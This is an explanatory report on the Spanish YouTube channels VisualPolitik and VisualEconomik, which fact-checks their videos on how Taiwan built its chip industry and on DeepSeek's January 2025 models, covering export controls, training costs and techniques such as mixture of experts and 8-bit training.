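# Videos by VisualPolitik and its sister channel VisualEconomik on the US–China AI race and chip war

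## The channels, their audience and their videos on AI and chips

VisualPolitik is a Spanish YouTube channel that explains world politics and economics, usually one country or one dispute at a time. Enrique Fonseca, Alberto Rodríguez and Enrique Couto founded it in the mid-2010s. It has English and German versions and a sister channel on economics, VisualEconomik, which publishes in Spanish and English. Two VisualEconomik videos deal at length with the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence and the computer chips that AI needs. One is about how Taiwan came to make the world's most advanced chips. The other, from January 2025, is about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released its R1 model that month.

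Sources disagree on when VisualPolitik started. A copy of its Wikipedia article gives 2 February 2016, while RationalWiki's *VisualPolitik*, an entry in an openly partisan wiki written by volunteers, gives 2017. The earlier date is more likely because the English version, VisualPolitik EN, joined YouTube on 22 January 2017, according to *VisualPolitik EN YouTube Channel Stats*, a page from vidIQ, which sells analytics tools to video makers. If the Spanish original had also begun in 2017, it would have started at most three weeks before its first foreign edition.

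The channel description on the same vidIQ page names a company called Bulaprojekts as the producer of VisualPolitik EN. It does not mention VisualEconomik, so it is unclear whether Bulaprojekts also produces that channel.

According to RationalWiki, the English and German channels mostly translate the Spanish videos, which is why VisualPolitik EN has an unusual number of videos about Spain and Latin America for an English-language outlet. One episode description from early 2019 opens with a remark that the channel had recently published a lot about Venezuela. Simon Whistler, who presents many other educational and entertainment channels, hosted the English version for years. If the scripts are translations, the arguments in his videos come from the Spanish team and he only reads them.

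### Audience

The Spanish channel is by far the largest. It had about 2.9 million subscribers in early 2022, and CreatorDB's *Visualpolitik*, an automatically generated statistics page, showed 3.8 million on 26 July 2026, an increase of about 30 per cent. The subscriber count is probably accurate, but the page's smaller details are less reliable, because it describes VisualPolitik as a Spanish-language channel and also lists it as posting in English.

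VisualPolitik EN had close to a million subscribers in May 2020, according to RationalWiki, and 1.4 million on 18 September 2024, according to vidIQ, with no net gain over the previous 30 days. RationalWiki also reported more than 100 million total views for the channel in May 2020, but more than four years later vidIQ reported a lower total of 97.2 million. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the channel removed some old videos and their views no longer count towards the total.

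The vidIQ figures also give a rough idea of how many subscribers watch the videos. Total views had grown by 1.19 per cent in 30 days, or about 1.1 million. The channel was uploading 2.5 videos a week, or roughly eleven in that period. Even if all of those views had gone to the new videos, each would have averaged about 100,000, some 7 or 8 per cent of the subscriber count. The true share is lower, since old videos collect views as well. No comparable calculation is possible for the Spanish channel. CreatorDB gives it an "engagement" rate of 5.1 per cent against a category median of 1.5 per cent, while vidIQ gives the English channel 3.83 per cent and grades that as low. The two companies evidently measure engagement differently, so it would be a mistake to compare the channels on these rates.

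VisualPolitik is very big compared with its Spanish competitors. *The Cultural Battle on YouTube* (Carcavilla-Puey, García-Ortega and Rodríguez-Rodríguez, 2024) studied the five Spanish political video bloggers with the most subscribers. In March 2024 the largest of them, the economist Juan Ramón Rallo, had 678,000, and the smallest, Begoña Gerpe, had 410,000. The five had 2.75 million in total, fewer than VisualPolitik alone had two years earlier. VisualPolitik was not in the sample, which included only channels where one person delivers a monologue to a camera. Its subscribers also need not all be in Spain, since publishing in Spanish gives it a potential audience across Latin America.

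YouTube is an important news source in Spain. Carcavilla-Puey and colleagues cite the 2023 Digital News Report, a yearly international survey of news habits, in which 30 per cent of Spanish adults used YouTube for news every week. The figure was 27 per cent for Facebook and 23 per cent for the websites and apps of all media companies combined. A video from a channel like this may therefore be the longest treatment of the chip dispute that a fair number of viewers ever encounter.

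### What the episodes cover

There is no confirmed VisualPolitik or VisualPolitik EN episode on AI chips, export controls, Huawei, China's AI plans or AI regulation. This is weak evidence that the channels haven't covered these topics, because the best record of episodes is a podcast version of VisualPolitik EN with 32 entries, and the YouTube channel had 575 videos by September 2024. The podcast is also old. The 20 descriptions on Castbox's *VisualPolitik EN* deal with events such as the Hanoi summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un and the attacks on oil tankers near the Strait of Hormuz, which places most of them in the first half of 2019. The United States did not restrict AI chips as a class until more than three years later.

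The old episodes give a fair idea of the format. Those with a listed length on Apple Podcasts' *VisualPolitik EN* run for 12 to 15 minutes, and their titles have key words in capitals ("Why does GERMANY hate NUCLEAR POWER so much?"). A typical description outlines a situation, presents a puzzle and ends with questions the video is meant to answer. The makers are willing to take a side. In the description of the Hanoi summit episode, for instance, they wrote that the media had called the meeting a complete failure and that VisualPolitik saw reasons to doubt it.

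China comes up often. The episode nearest to the chip war is about how China acquires military technology. According to its description on Castbox, China faces an existential threat and so needs to expand its armed forces. It has been building a chain of ports from the South China Sea to Africa that could double as naval bases. But it lacks technology, and catching up with the West is hard, so Xi Jinping has found a less direct route, which the description does not reveal. Another episode covers the "petroyuan", China's attempt to have oil traded in its own currency. Its description presents the plan as part of a wider contest that already includes the trade war, the Pacific and influence in Africa.

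A third episode, less directly related to chips, covers the European Union's decision to block a merger between Alstom and Siemens, two makers of high-speed trains. It uses the case to contrast French capitalism, which nurtures "national champions" and helps them expand abroad, with German capitalism, which trusts free competition. It also discusses whether Europe needs giant companies of its own to stand up to China. Governments face the same choice over semiconductors, because a single factory can cost more than ten billion dollars and few companies build one without some public help.

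### Criticism

RationalWiki has published the fullest criticism of VisualPolitik and makes two main complaints. It calls the channel "aggressively neoliberal", meaning that many of its videos recommend free trade and tax breaks for large businesses as the main way to achieve economic development. It also says the makers research carelessly and put quantity ahead of quality.

RationalWiki's example of both is a video on New Zealand. The video presented the country as a great success of "Rogernomics", the programme of deregulation, privatisation and subsidy cuts that the finance minister Roger Douglas began in 1984. To illustrate the bad times before the reforms, it used footage of a demonstration from the early 1980s and implied that economic turmoil had caused it. The demonstrators were protesting against apartheid in South Africa. This is the most useful item in the entry because it is specific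 enough for anyone to check. The mistake is worse than a wrong date because the video used the footage as evidence of what the country was like before the reforms. It doesn't show that the video was wrong about the reforms' success. Judging whether they made New Zealand richer would take economic data, which RationalWiki doesn't provide.

RationalWiki's remaining charges are looser. It accuses the videos on Canada of oversimplifying the country's politics and cheering for Justin Trudeau's government. Trudeau led a centre-left party, so this complaint is hard to reconcile with the first one. The entry also mocks the videos for using the same three songs every time, pausing for too long, and having a narrator read captions slowly to fill time. The 575 videos published between January 2017 and September 2024 work out at about three every two weeks, which is fast for researched videos on unfamiliar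 countries but not fast enough to suggest a content mill.

RationalWiki's entry on VisualPolitik is a weak basis for judging the channel. The site has a declared point of view, much of the entry is meant to be funny, and the founding year it gives is probably wrong. There is no known public reply from the channel's makers, and no known academic study of VisualPolitik that could confirm or correct the entry.

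The nearest academic work is on the channel's competitors. Carcavilla-Puey and colleagues took the five most-viewed videos of 2023 from each of five bloggers, 25 videos and 427 minutes in all, and sorted them by theme, approach and tone. Economic liberalism, in the European sense of free markets and a small state, was a recurring theme. Rallo argued for it in the style of a university lecture, and three of his five videos praised the policies of Argentina's president, Javier Milei. Víctor Domínguez, who runs the channel Wall Street Wolverine, argued for much the same thing with far more contempt for his opponents. If VisualPolitik does lean towards free markets, it shares that leaning with other popular Spanish political channels. The study did not check the bloggers' facts, so it has no bearing on the charge of carelessness.

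According to its description on Castbox, an episode marking the euro's twentieth anniversary was sponsored by the European Central Bank, which issues the currency and also supported the team's trip to Frankfurt. The makers disclosed this, but the bank was still helping to pay for a video that assessed how well its own currency had done. Viewers can check the description of any episode for a similar disclosure.

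### AI chips and the American export controls

An AI chip is a processor suited to the multiplications and additions that make up most of the calculations in training and running AI models. A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. To process text, a computer converts it into numbers, multiplies them by large grids of parameters and adds up the products. A training run sets the parameters by doing this over a vast quantity of text and adjusting them slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors.

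Most of the multiplications within one grid do not depend on each other, so a machine can do them at the same time. An ordinary processor has a small number of powerful cores suited to doing varied tasks in sequence, while the graphics processors that Nvidia designs have thousands of simpler units that all do the same operation at once. The links between chips also matter, because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Developers spread a training run over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and a chip with slow links spends much of its time waiting.

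Demand for these chips rests on the belief that bigger AI systems trained on more data will be better. A speaker in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post attributes most of the optimism about AI to this belief and says that bigger systems need better chips. The speaker adds that governments, like technology companies, now treat computing power as a measure of success, and that China has set a goal for increasing it. GZERO Media's *Enter the chip wars* also describes the military stakes, which concerned Washington most.

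On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that met two thresholds together. The first was the ability to exchange 600 gigabytes or more per second with other chips. The second was a score of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, met both thresholds. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992.

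Besides finished chips, the rule covered the software for designing advanced chips and the American equipment and components for making them, according to Agenda Pública, a Spanish policy analysis site. The site also stresses the rule's reach into third countries. Companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, depend on American technology, which gave Washington influence over what they could do for Chinese customers. The rule extended to all of China an approach the United States had already used against Huawei, with devastating effect on its chip-design subsidiary HiSilicon.

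The rule covered only chips that crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing down the links and leaving the calculating speed largely alone. It did this with two models, the A800 and the H800. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test for links, so a calculation score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of smaller chips. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or higher. The department extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, because chips sold there could end up in China.

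## The video on how Taiwan came to make the world's advanced chips

The first of the two VisualEconomik videos tells the history of Taiwan's chip industry. Its English transcript is on VoiceTube, a site for learning English from subtitled videos, where a user posted it on 26 August 2023 under the title "How Taiwan Became a Tech Powerhouse". The video shows a news headline about Nancy Pelosi's August 2022 trip to Taiwan, so it probably came out between those dates. A note in the subtitles calls Pelosi a former Speaker of the House, which suggests a date after she left that post in January 2023, but whoever prepared the subtitles may have added the note later. The number of YouTube views is unknown, and the 257 views shown on VoiceTube are almost certainly the site's own count.

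The presenter begins by comparing chips with oil. Countries fought hundreds of battles over oil in the 20th century, and today they fight over chips, at least politically. AMD, Nvidia and Apple design their own processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and even Intel has TSMC make its graphics processors. China could therefore cut off much of the world's supply of advanced chips by invading Taiwan, or just blockading it. The presenter concludes that this would give China enormous political power and weaken Western armies, whose weapons need such chips.

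The comparison with oil is common. *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company* (Chiang, 2022) also describes chips as "a new oil", and the summary of the German Marshall Fund podcast episode *Chip Wars Revisited* calls them the most strategic resource of the century. But a captured oil field is still valuable because the oil is in the ground, whereas a chip factory needs a steady supply of foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and designs.

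Most of the video is about how a poor island got into this position. In the 1970s Taiwan had factories that assembled foreign components, but it was hard to move beyond assembly because chip factories were expensive, trained engineers were scarce, and a chip could become obsolete before its maker had fixed its faults. The presenter sums up the government's response as "copying, investing, and educating".

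### Copying, investing and educating

Taiwan copied foreign technology legally, by licensing it. In 1973 the government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which used public money to buy the licences and passed the technology on to Taiwanese companies. The presenter's example is a licence from RCA, an American electronics company, for two chipmaking processes. The video, citing Tung's *Taiwan’s Semiconductor Industry* (2001), dates the agreement to 1975. The IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*, a biography of an engineer who worked on the project, gives the date of signing as 5 March 1976. Robert Tsao, who later ran the chipmaker UMC, also gave the year as 1976 in an interview for the Computer History Museum (2012). The video is therefore probably a year out, but this doesn't affect its argument.

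According to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*, ITRI sent engineers to RCA's American sites for a year of training, so "copying" is a poor description of what Taiwan got from RCA. One group studied chip design in New Jersey, another learned to improve manufacturing in Ohio, and others covered quality checks in California and equipment in Florida. ITRI then opened a demonstration factory in 1977. Within six months, 70 per cent of its chips worked, compared with 50 per cent at RCA's factories. It made chips for electronic watches with a 7.5-micron process, much coarser than the 3-micron process that advanced computers needed. Watch chips were a sensible place to start because they were easier to make and still sold at a reasonable profit.

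The video's second example of copying looks wrong. The presenter claims that UMC copied CD and DVD technology in six months in the early 1990s and became the world's largest producer, making up to five million discs a month. But DVDs did not go on sale until 1996, and UMC was a chip company. The Computer History Museum's *Tsao, Robert H. C. (Shin-Chen) oral history* describes it as a small-scale manufacturer that grew out of ITRI's first production line. The scriptwriters may have confused it with CMC Magnetics, a Taiwanese disc maker.

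The presenter's description of ITRI as a shared laboratory for companies that could not afford their own is better supported. The video's example is computerised testing, which replaced slow manual checks. Asterisk describes a similar service for photomasks, the templates that carry a chip's pattern. Manufacturers need copies of these templates, which Taiwanese companies could not make themselves. In 1979 ITRI licensed the copying technique from an American company and began supplying the copies.

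The second part of the strategy was to make investment less risky. The government set up science parks with suitable infrastructure, light regulation and very low taxes. According to the presenter, who cites no source, chip companies paid barely 1.5 per cent tax on their profits in the 1990s, while companies in other countries typically paid around 20 per cent. The 20 per cent must mean tax actually paid after deductions, since the American federal rate on company profits was 34 or 35 per cent throughout the decade. Asterisk confirms that companies in the Hsinchu park, the first and most important, got tax benefits, cheap loans and exemptions from tariffs, but describes the supply of engineers as a bigger attraction.

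The government also bought shares in new companies. The presenter says that, through ITRI, it put up 48 per cent of the investment in TSMC, which was founded in 1987. Chiang gives no percentages but names the founders as the government, the Dutch company Philips and other private investors, which is consistent with a state share of about half. "Through ITRI" may be misleading, because Asterisk describes ITRI's contribution as staff and training. More seriously, the presenter mentions Philips as an early investor in Taiwanese factories but leaves it out of the founding of TSMC, which makes the company look more like a purely Taiwanese achievement than it was. Philips supplied both capital and more modern chip technology.

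The presenter exaggerates Taiwan's lack of education. Taiwan lengthened compulsory schooling from six years to nine in 1968, but he says that basic schooling was not compulsory until then and that people "could not even read". Taiwan also had some engineers. Chun-yen Chang, who graduated from Cheng Kung University in 1960, recalled in an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011) that he took a course on transistors in his final year. According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, an American study, Chiao Tung University opened in Hsinchu in 1958 and was the first in Taiwan to run a semiconductor laboratory. The university later supplied many of ITRI's first researchers.

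Still, highly trained staff were scarce, and only 10 of ITRI's first 400 employees had doctorates. The presenter says that companies gave universities equipment and took students as interns, and that the government helped people work abroad and return. Asterisk adds that the Hsinchu park offered returning engineers good housing and a bilingual school, and that ITRI wanted 15 per cent of its staff to leave each year. Most of those who left joined Taiwanese companies and took their practical knowledge with them. By the late 1990s about 40 per cent of the managers in the park had worked at ITRI.

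### Why chip designers chose TSMC

The presenter says Taiwan overtook the countries it had learned from because of Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC. Chang was born in mainland China and had spent almost four decades in the United States when the Taiwanese government recruited him, though the video portrays him as one of the Taiwanese who went abroad and came back. He became president of ITRI, which was trying to develop its own advanced chips. According to Asterisk, Chang thought Taiwan was unlikely to design chips that could compete globally, so he turned the programme into a company that would manufacture chips designed by others.

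In the 1980s most chips came from companies such as Intel and Samsung, which designed, made and sold their own. Smaller companies that only designed chips had to pay one of these manufacturers to produce them, and had to hand over a chip's complete layout before it went on sale. A manufacturer with a competing product could learn from the design or copy it, and had a reason to make its own chips first when its factory was busy. A contract could forbid some of this, but a small company would struggle to prove a breach and could be out of business before it won in court.

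TSMC had no chips of its own to sell. It made money only when customers sent it designs, so stealing a design would have scared off its other customers. This argument is the strongest part of the video, and Chiang also uses it to explain why customers such as Apple trust TSMC. In 2022 Chiang judged Samsung's technology to be about as good as TSMC's, yet TSMC was expected to take 56 per cent of that year's contract chipmaking revenue and Samsung 16 per cent. Customers' distrust of Samsung as a competitor probably explains part of that gap, and so does cost, since Samsung had yet to show that it could make its newest chips as cheaply.

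The presenter's other explanation is that TSMC became more efficient by doing only one thing. The video only touches on a further advantage, which is that a manufacturer with many customers can fill its factories more easily than one that depends on its own products. This matters because a chip factory costs billions of dollars whether it is full or half empty. When one customer's sales fall, another's may rise. The model also let people start chip companies without building factories, which created more customers for TSMC.

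Other Taiwanese companies specialised too. The video shows a diagram from 2014 that divides the industry into production steps, each with its own group of companies. The National Academies counted 129 chip-design companies in the Hsinchu park alone, along with 17 that made chips and five that made photomasks. But UMC only began turning itself into a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others, in 1995, eight years after TSMC opened, so it can't have been obvious to everyone in Taiwan that Chang had found the right model.

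### What China could gain from a blockade or an invasion

Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips is as large as the presenter suggests. According to figures that Chiang cites, in 2019 it made 92 per cent of the world's logic chips (the kind that do calculations) below 10 nanometres, the most advanced class. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at more than 90 per cent. But the United States made 43 per cent of logic chips in the less advanced 10 to 22 nanometre range in 2019. The presenter goes too far in saying that Western weapons need chips "only produced on this island". The F-35 fighter uses TSMC chips, but Chiang considers it uncertain how much the Pentagon relies on the company overall.

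A blockade would therefore do the damage that the presenter describes. It might also give China some bargaining power, because China could offer to let the chips out again. An invasion is less likely to give it that power. In August 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate because they depend on a "real-time connection with the outside world", as quoted in DW's *How Taiwanese semiconductors reign supreme*. Liu had an obvious interest in discouraging an attack, but the factories do depend on foreign suppliers. Their machines come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and Japan is especially strong in materials. Those countries would be very unlikely to keep supplying a captured factory, which could run on its stocks for a while before parts wore out and chemicals ran short.

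The foundry model is another obstacle, because TSMC makes chips that its customers design, and Apple and Nvidia would be very unlikely to send new designs to a factory under Chinese control. Chinese designers could still use the capacity, including Huawei, which was a TSMC customer until American restrictions stopped it. A working factory would therefore be valuable to China, but China would have to run it without the factory's usual suppliers.

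China would also lose chips it needs. Chinese companies made only about 6 per cent of the chips sold in China in 2020, and the country imports advanced ones from Taiwan and South Korea for the electronics it assembles. This is the basis of the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it because an attack would hurt China as well. Craig Addison, the journalist who coined the phrase, told Cristina J. Orgaz of BBC News Mundo that an attack would have very severe consequences for China, including serious damage to its economy. Chiang thinks the industry also endangers Taiwan, because it gives China another reason to want the island.

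The video leaves out the American export controls of October 2022, which have weakened the shield in one respect. China can no longer freely buy the most powerful AI chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia, so it would lose less of that supply in a blockade than the United States would. China would still lose chips for phones, cars and computers.

Factories abroad could reduce the danger, but they are expensive and slow to build. In 2022 about 90 per cent of TSMC's capacity was in Taiwan. James Ellis, a retired American admiral, said on a Hoover Institution (2023) podcast that TSMC had told his study group its chips would cost 40 per cent more to make in Arizona. His colleague Glenn Tiffert called the idea that the United States could soon supply all its own chips "fanciful". TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona factory in late 2024. It is hard to tell how much production had moved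 out of Taiwan by 2026, because the usual figure of 90 per cent covers all of TSMC, including whatever it makes abroad. In April 2026 the German broadcaster DW still described the island as a critical global chokepoint.

### Does the video have a free-market slant?

RationalWiki's charge that VisualPolitik promotes free markets does not fit this VisualEconomik video well. The presenter praises low taxes and light regulation, but spends longer on a state institute, state purchases of technology and state investment in private companies. Tung, the economist whose paper the video cites, similarly argues that the government acted as a catalyst in areas where private investors would not invest, and helped create companies that private managers then ran. He adds that it never tried to manage the industry's development in detail. K-Developedia, a Korean site on economic development, describes Taiwan's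 approach as more market-oriented than that of South Korea, where the government gave substantial support to a few selected conglomerates.

The presenter's closing list of reasons for Taiwan's success is slightly slanted because it leaves out the government's role as an investor. It includes specialisation, flexible investment, technology parks and ties to universities and foreign markets, all in a setting of low taxes and cheap labour.

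If anything, the video is too kind to the state. The presenter says that the science parks and public investment "worked perfectly" and mentions no opposition to the government's plans. In the 1970s, some Taiwanese officials and Chinese-American engineers argued that the state should create good conditions for innovation and stay out of making and selling chips, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024). The government overruled them, and the chip industry became very successful. But a campaign to build a biotechnology industry, which began in 1982, had produced only modest results thirty years later, according to the National Academies. A history of the chip industry alone therefore makes the government look better at choosing industries than it was.

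By the 1990s private companies had begun to see ITRI as a competitor. According to Asterisk, UMC's chairman objected when the institute set out to develop more advanced chips, even though UMC had started with ITRI's factory and engineers. In 1993 the economics ministry cancelled the institute's guaranteed annual budget. The presenter doesn't use this episode, though it would have suited a channel that wanted to argue for a smaller state.

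The video ends with the question of whether other countries could repeat Taiwan's strategy, but it omits some of the conditions that made it possible. One party held a monopoly on power until 1990, which let officials plan years ahead with little political pressure. Conscription also helped, because graduates could work at ITRI for four years instead of doing military service, and about 400 joined each year. A country that tried the strategy now would also have to compete with TSMC, which had no rival of its kind when it opened in 1987.

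## The January 2025 DeepSeek video on cost and engineering

The second VisualEconomik video is in Spanish. Its title, "DEEPSEEK La IA que AMENAZA la hegemonía tecnológica de EEUU", means "DeepSeek, the AI that threatens the technological dominance of the US". A rough English translation is available as GoTranscript's *Impact of China's AI on Wall Street and NVIDIA's Plunge* (2025). It conveys the presenter's argument clearly enough but is often too literal to show his exact wording. Where he suspects something fishy, it translates a Spanish idiom word for word as "a cat locked up". The upload date and view count are unknown. The presenter discusses the fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January, and the translation dates from 29 January, so the video must have come out within about two days of the fall.

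The presenter, who calls himself Oscar, changes his mind about halfway through the video. He begins by declaring that the Chinese have humiliated the best American technology. He says that Microsoft, Meta and Google had invested tens of billions of dollars in AI, and that DeepSeek had achieved the same results with $5 million and fewer than 200 employees. He gives three technical reasons for this success, though he admits he is no technology expert. He then questions whether any of this is true, and decides that DeepSeek made real improvements but is probably not as cheap or as powerful as it promises. He ends by arguing that the damage to American companies would be limited even if every claim were true.

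The turn keeps the video lively, but the presenter never explains what the 5 million dollars covers. The figure is close to the actual amount for a small part of the cost. Viewers who stop early are left with a misleading comparison, and those who keep watching hear that the figure may be a lie.

### What the 5 million dollars paid for

The figure comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and then built R1 on it. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the Nvidia chips with slowed links. It calculated the cost by counting chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and assuming a rent of $2 for each. It later did the same for R1 in a revised version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

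| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning from 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning of its answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1: additional training | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| V3 and R1 together | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

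A token is a word or a piece of one. The presenter's figure is slightly low and is for V3, although R1 added only about 5 per cent.

The assumed rent makes little difference. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses an April 2026 price of $2.49 an hour for the similar H100 chip, and at that price V3 would have cost $6.9 million. The number of hours is plausible too. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its main training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, calculations. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion a second for each chip, roughly a sixth of an H800's maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, so DeepSeek didn't need a secret stock of chips to do this.

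When DeepSeek published the figure, it stated that the total excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which developers remove one part of a design to see how much it contributes. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a final training run may use a fifth or less of all the computing in a development programme. At that ratio, all the computing for V3's development would have cost at least $28 million.

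Staff pay is another omission. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, puts DeepSeek's workforce at about 150, which supports the presenter's "fewer than 200". But it also mentions alleged salary offers of more than $1.3 million for promising candidates.

DeepSeek also used its own chips. *DeepSeek y Trump 2.0*, a paper for the Spanish think tank Elcano (García García, 2025), says an H800 could have cost between $30,000 and $70,000, depending on when DeepSeek bought it. At those prices, the 2,048 chips would have cost between $61 million and $143 million. Patel and colleagues estimated spending on servers at about $1.6 billion for the whole fleet, which DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it. Adding these sums to the $5.6 million would count some spending twice, because that figure is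 based on rental prices, which already include a share of the purchase price. Rental prices are a reasonable way to estimate the cost of one training run, but not the cost of building a company that can do one.

DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's spending. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says DeepSeek did not include such text on purpose. V3 could have learned from those answers without DeepSeek paying to develop the models that wrote them.

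The presenter's comparison with tens of billions of dollars is therefore unfair, because it compares one training run with everything the American companies had invested. A better comparison is with the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, for which *LLMs4All* (2025) gives an estimate of $50 million to $100 million, or 9 to 18 times as much as V3. Ordinary progress explains much of that gap. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year, or about elevenfold over the 21 months between the two releases. V3 was also clearly better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but by far less than the video suggested.

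### A fiftieth of the computing power

The presenter says that DeepSeek needs only a fiftieth of the computing capacity of conventional AI. The figure probably comes from a claim about cost. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes V3's $5.6 million as a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. Even that looks exaggerated, since it implies that the other models cost about $280 million each.

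The best comparison for computing power is Meta's Llama 3, an American model whose training hours are public. García García gives 30.8 million chip-hours for Llama 3 and 2.8 million for V3, a ratio of eleven to one. The hours are comparable because Meta used H100s, which calculate as fast as H800s. That is an impressive saving, but the presenter's figure is more than four times as large.

### Specialised modules

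Nearly all of the saving over Llama comes from what the presenter calls specialised modules, a design known as "mixture of experts". The largest Llama 3 model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). The two companies trained their models on similar amounts of text, so training V3 took about an eleventh (37/405) of the calculations.

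V3 processes a token in 61 successive layers. All but the first three contain 257 small networks, called "experts". One expert handles every token. A component called a router scores the other 256 for each token, picks the eight with the highest scores and combines their results. The router can keep choosing the same few experts, so that the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek added an adjustment to each expert's score that goes down when the expert is overloaded and up when it is underused.

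The presenter is right that inactive modules use no computing power, but his contrast with "an AI that covers everything" is misleading, because V3 covers everything too. Developers don't assign one expert to economics and another to medicine. Any specialisation emerges during training, and the router selects experts separately for every token in every layer. Inactive experts also still take up memory. In DeepSeek's own service, the smallest group of machines for generating V3's answers had 320 chips. The design wasn't new, since the French company Mistral had released a well-known model of this type in 2023.

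The presenter doesn't mention that mixture of experts also requires chips to constantly send tokens to one another, because the experts sit on different chips. This is a problem on the H800, which has slow links. DeepSeek found that communication would take about as long as calculation, so its engineers rearranged the work to let a chip exchange data for one batch of text while calculating for another.

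### 8-bit numbers

The first of the presenter's three reasons is that DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, so it could do four times as much with the same memory. Numbers with fewer bits take less space and are quicker to multiply, but they are less exact. The 8-bit format DeepSeek chose can only represent values between 1 and 2 in steps of one eighth, so 1.3 is rounded to 1.25.

The presenter uses the wrong baseline. Developers already did most training in 16 bits, and DeepSeek compared its method with 16-bit training, so the gain in calculating speed is at most twofold. DeepSeek also kept the sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the master copy of the parameters, in 16 or 32 bits.

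The hard part was keeping rounding errors from ruining the model. Before converting numbers to 8 bits, a program scales them to fit the format's narrow range. If it scales a large group together, one unusually big number can force the others close to zero. DeepSeek scaled small groups separately, such as 128 numbers at a time, and regularly moved running totals into 32-bit storage. It tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and their error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error of 16-bit versions. This was good engineering, but it gave DeepSeek little advantage over its main rivals, because according to Patel and colleagues the leading American laboratories had been training in 8 bits for some time.

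### Phrases instead of words

The presenter's other explanation is that DeepSeek reads whole phrases instead of single words, which makes it twice as fast and almost as precise. V3 reads text in tokens, like other language models. Most models learn to predict only the next token, while V3 also learns to predict the one after that. DeepSeek found that this additional training improved the model.

The second prediction can also speed up answers. V3 proposes two tokens at once, and the main model checks the second on its next step. If the guess is good, V3 saves a step. Otherwise, it discards the guess. DeepSeek reports that 85 to 90 per cent of the guesses pass, which makes V3 write 1.8 times as fast. "Twice as fast" is therefore a fair approximation, but it applies to writing answers and doesn't explain the low training cost. "Almost as precise" is wrong, because bad guesses slow V3 down without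 making its answers less accurate.

### How R1 learned to reason

All three explanations are about V3. The presenter doesn't explain how R1 learned to work through problems step by step, although it was R1's release that had alarmed investors. To teach R1 this, DeepSeek mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. For mathematics, a program checked the final result against the correct one, and for coding, it ran the model's code on test cases.

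DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. A more common method uses a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer should be. Comparing answers within a group makes that model unnecessary.

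DeepSeek first tried this on R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. During training, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages to produce R1.

### Were the Chinese claims false?

The presenter supports his doubts with earlier Chinese announcements that he considers exaggerated: a fusion reactor billed as an artificial sun, a 620 km/h magnetic train that was still experimental, and a Baidu self-driving demonstration that he says was partly pre-recorded. He gives no sources, and he may have confused the last example with the pre-recorded demonstrations at the 2023 launch of Baidu's chatbot.

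Even if all three are accurate, they are weak evidence about DeepSeek, a different company that had published a detailed technical account. It had released its models for anyone to run, though not the training data. García García points out that DeepSeek was more careful about the cost than the people who spread the story, and he reports signs that Chinese official media helped amplify it. Most of the exaggeration came from retellings, including the first half of this video.

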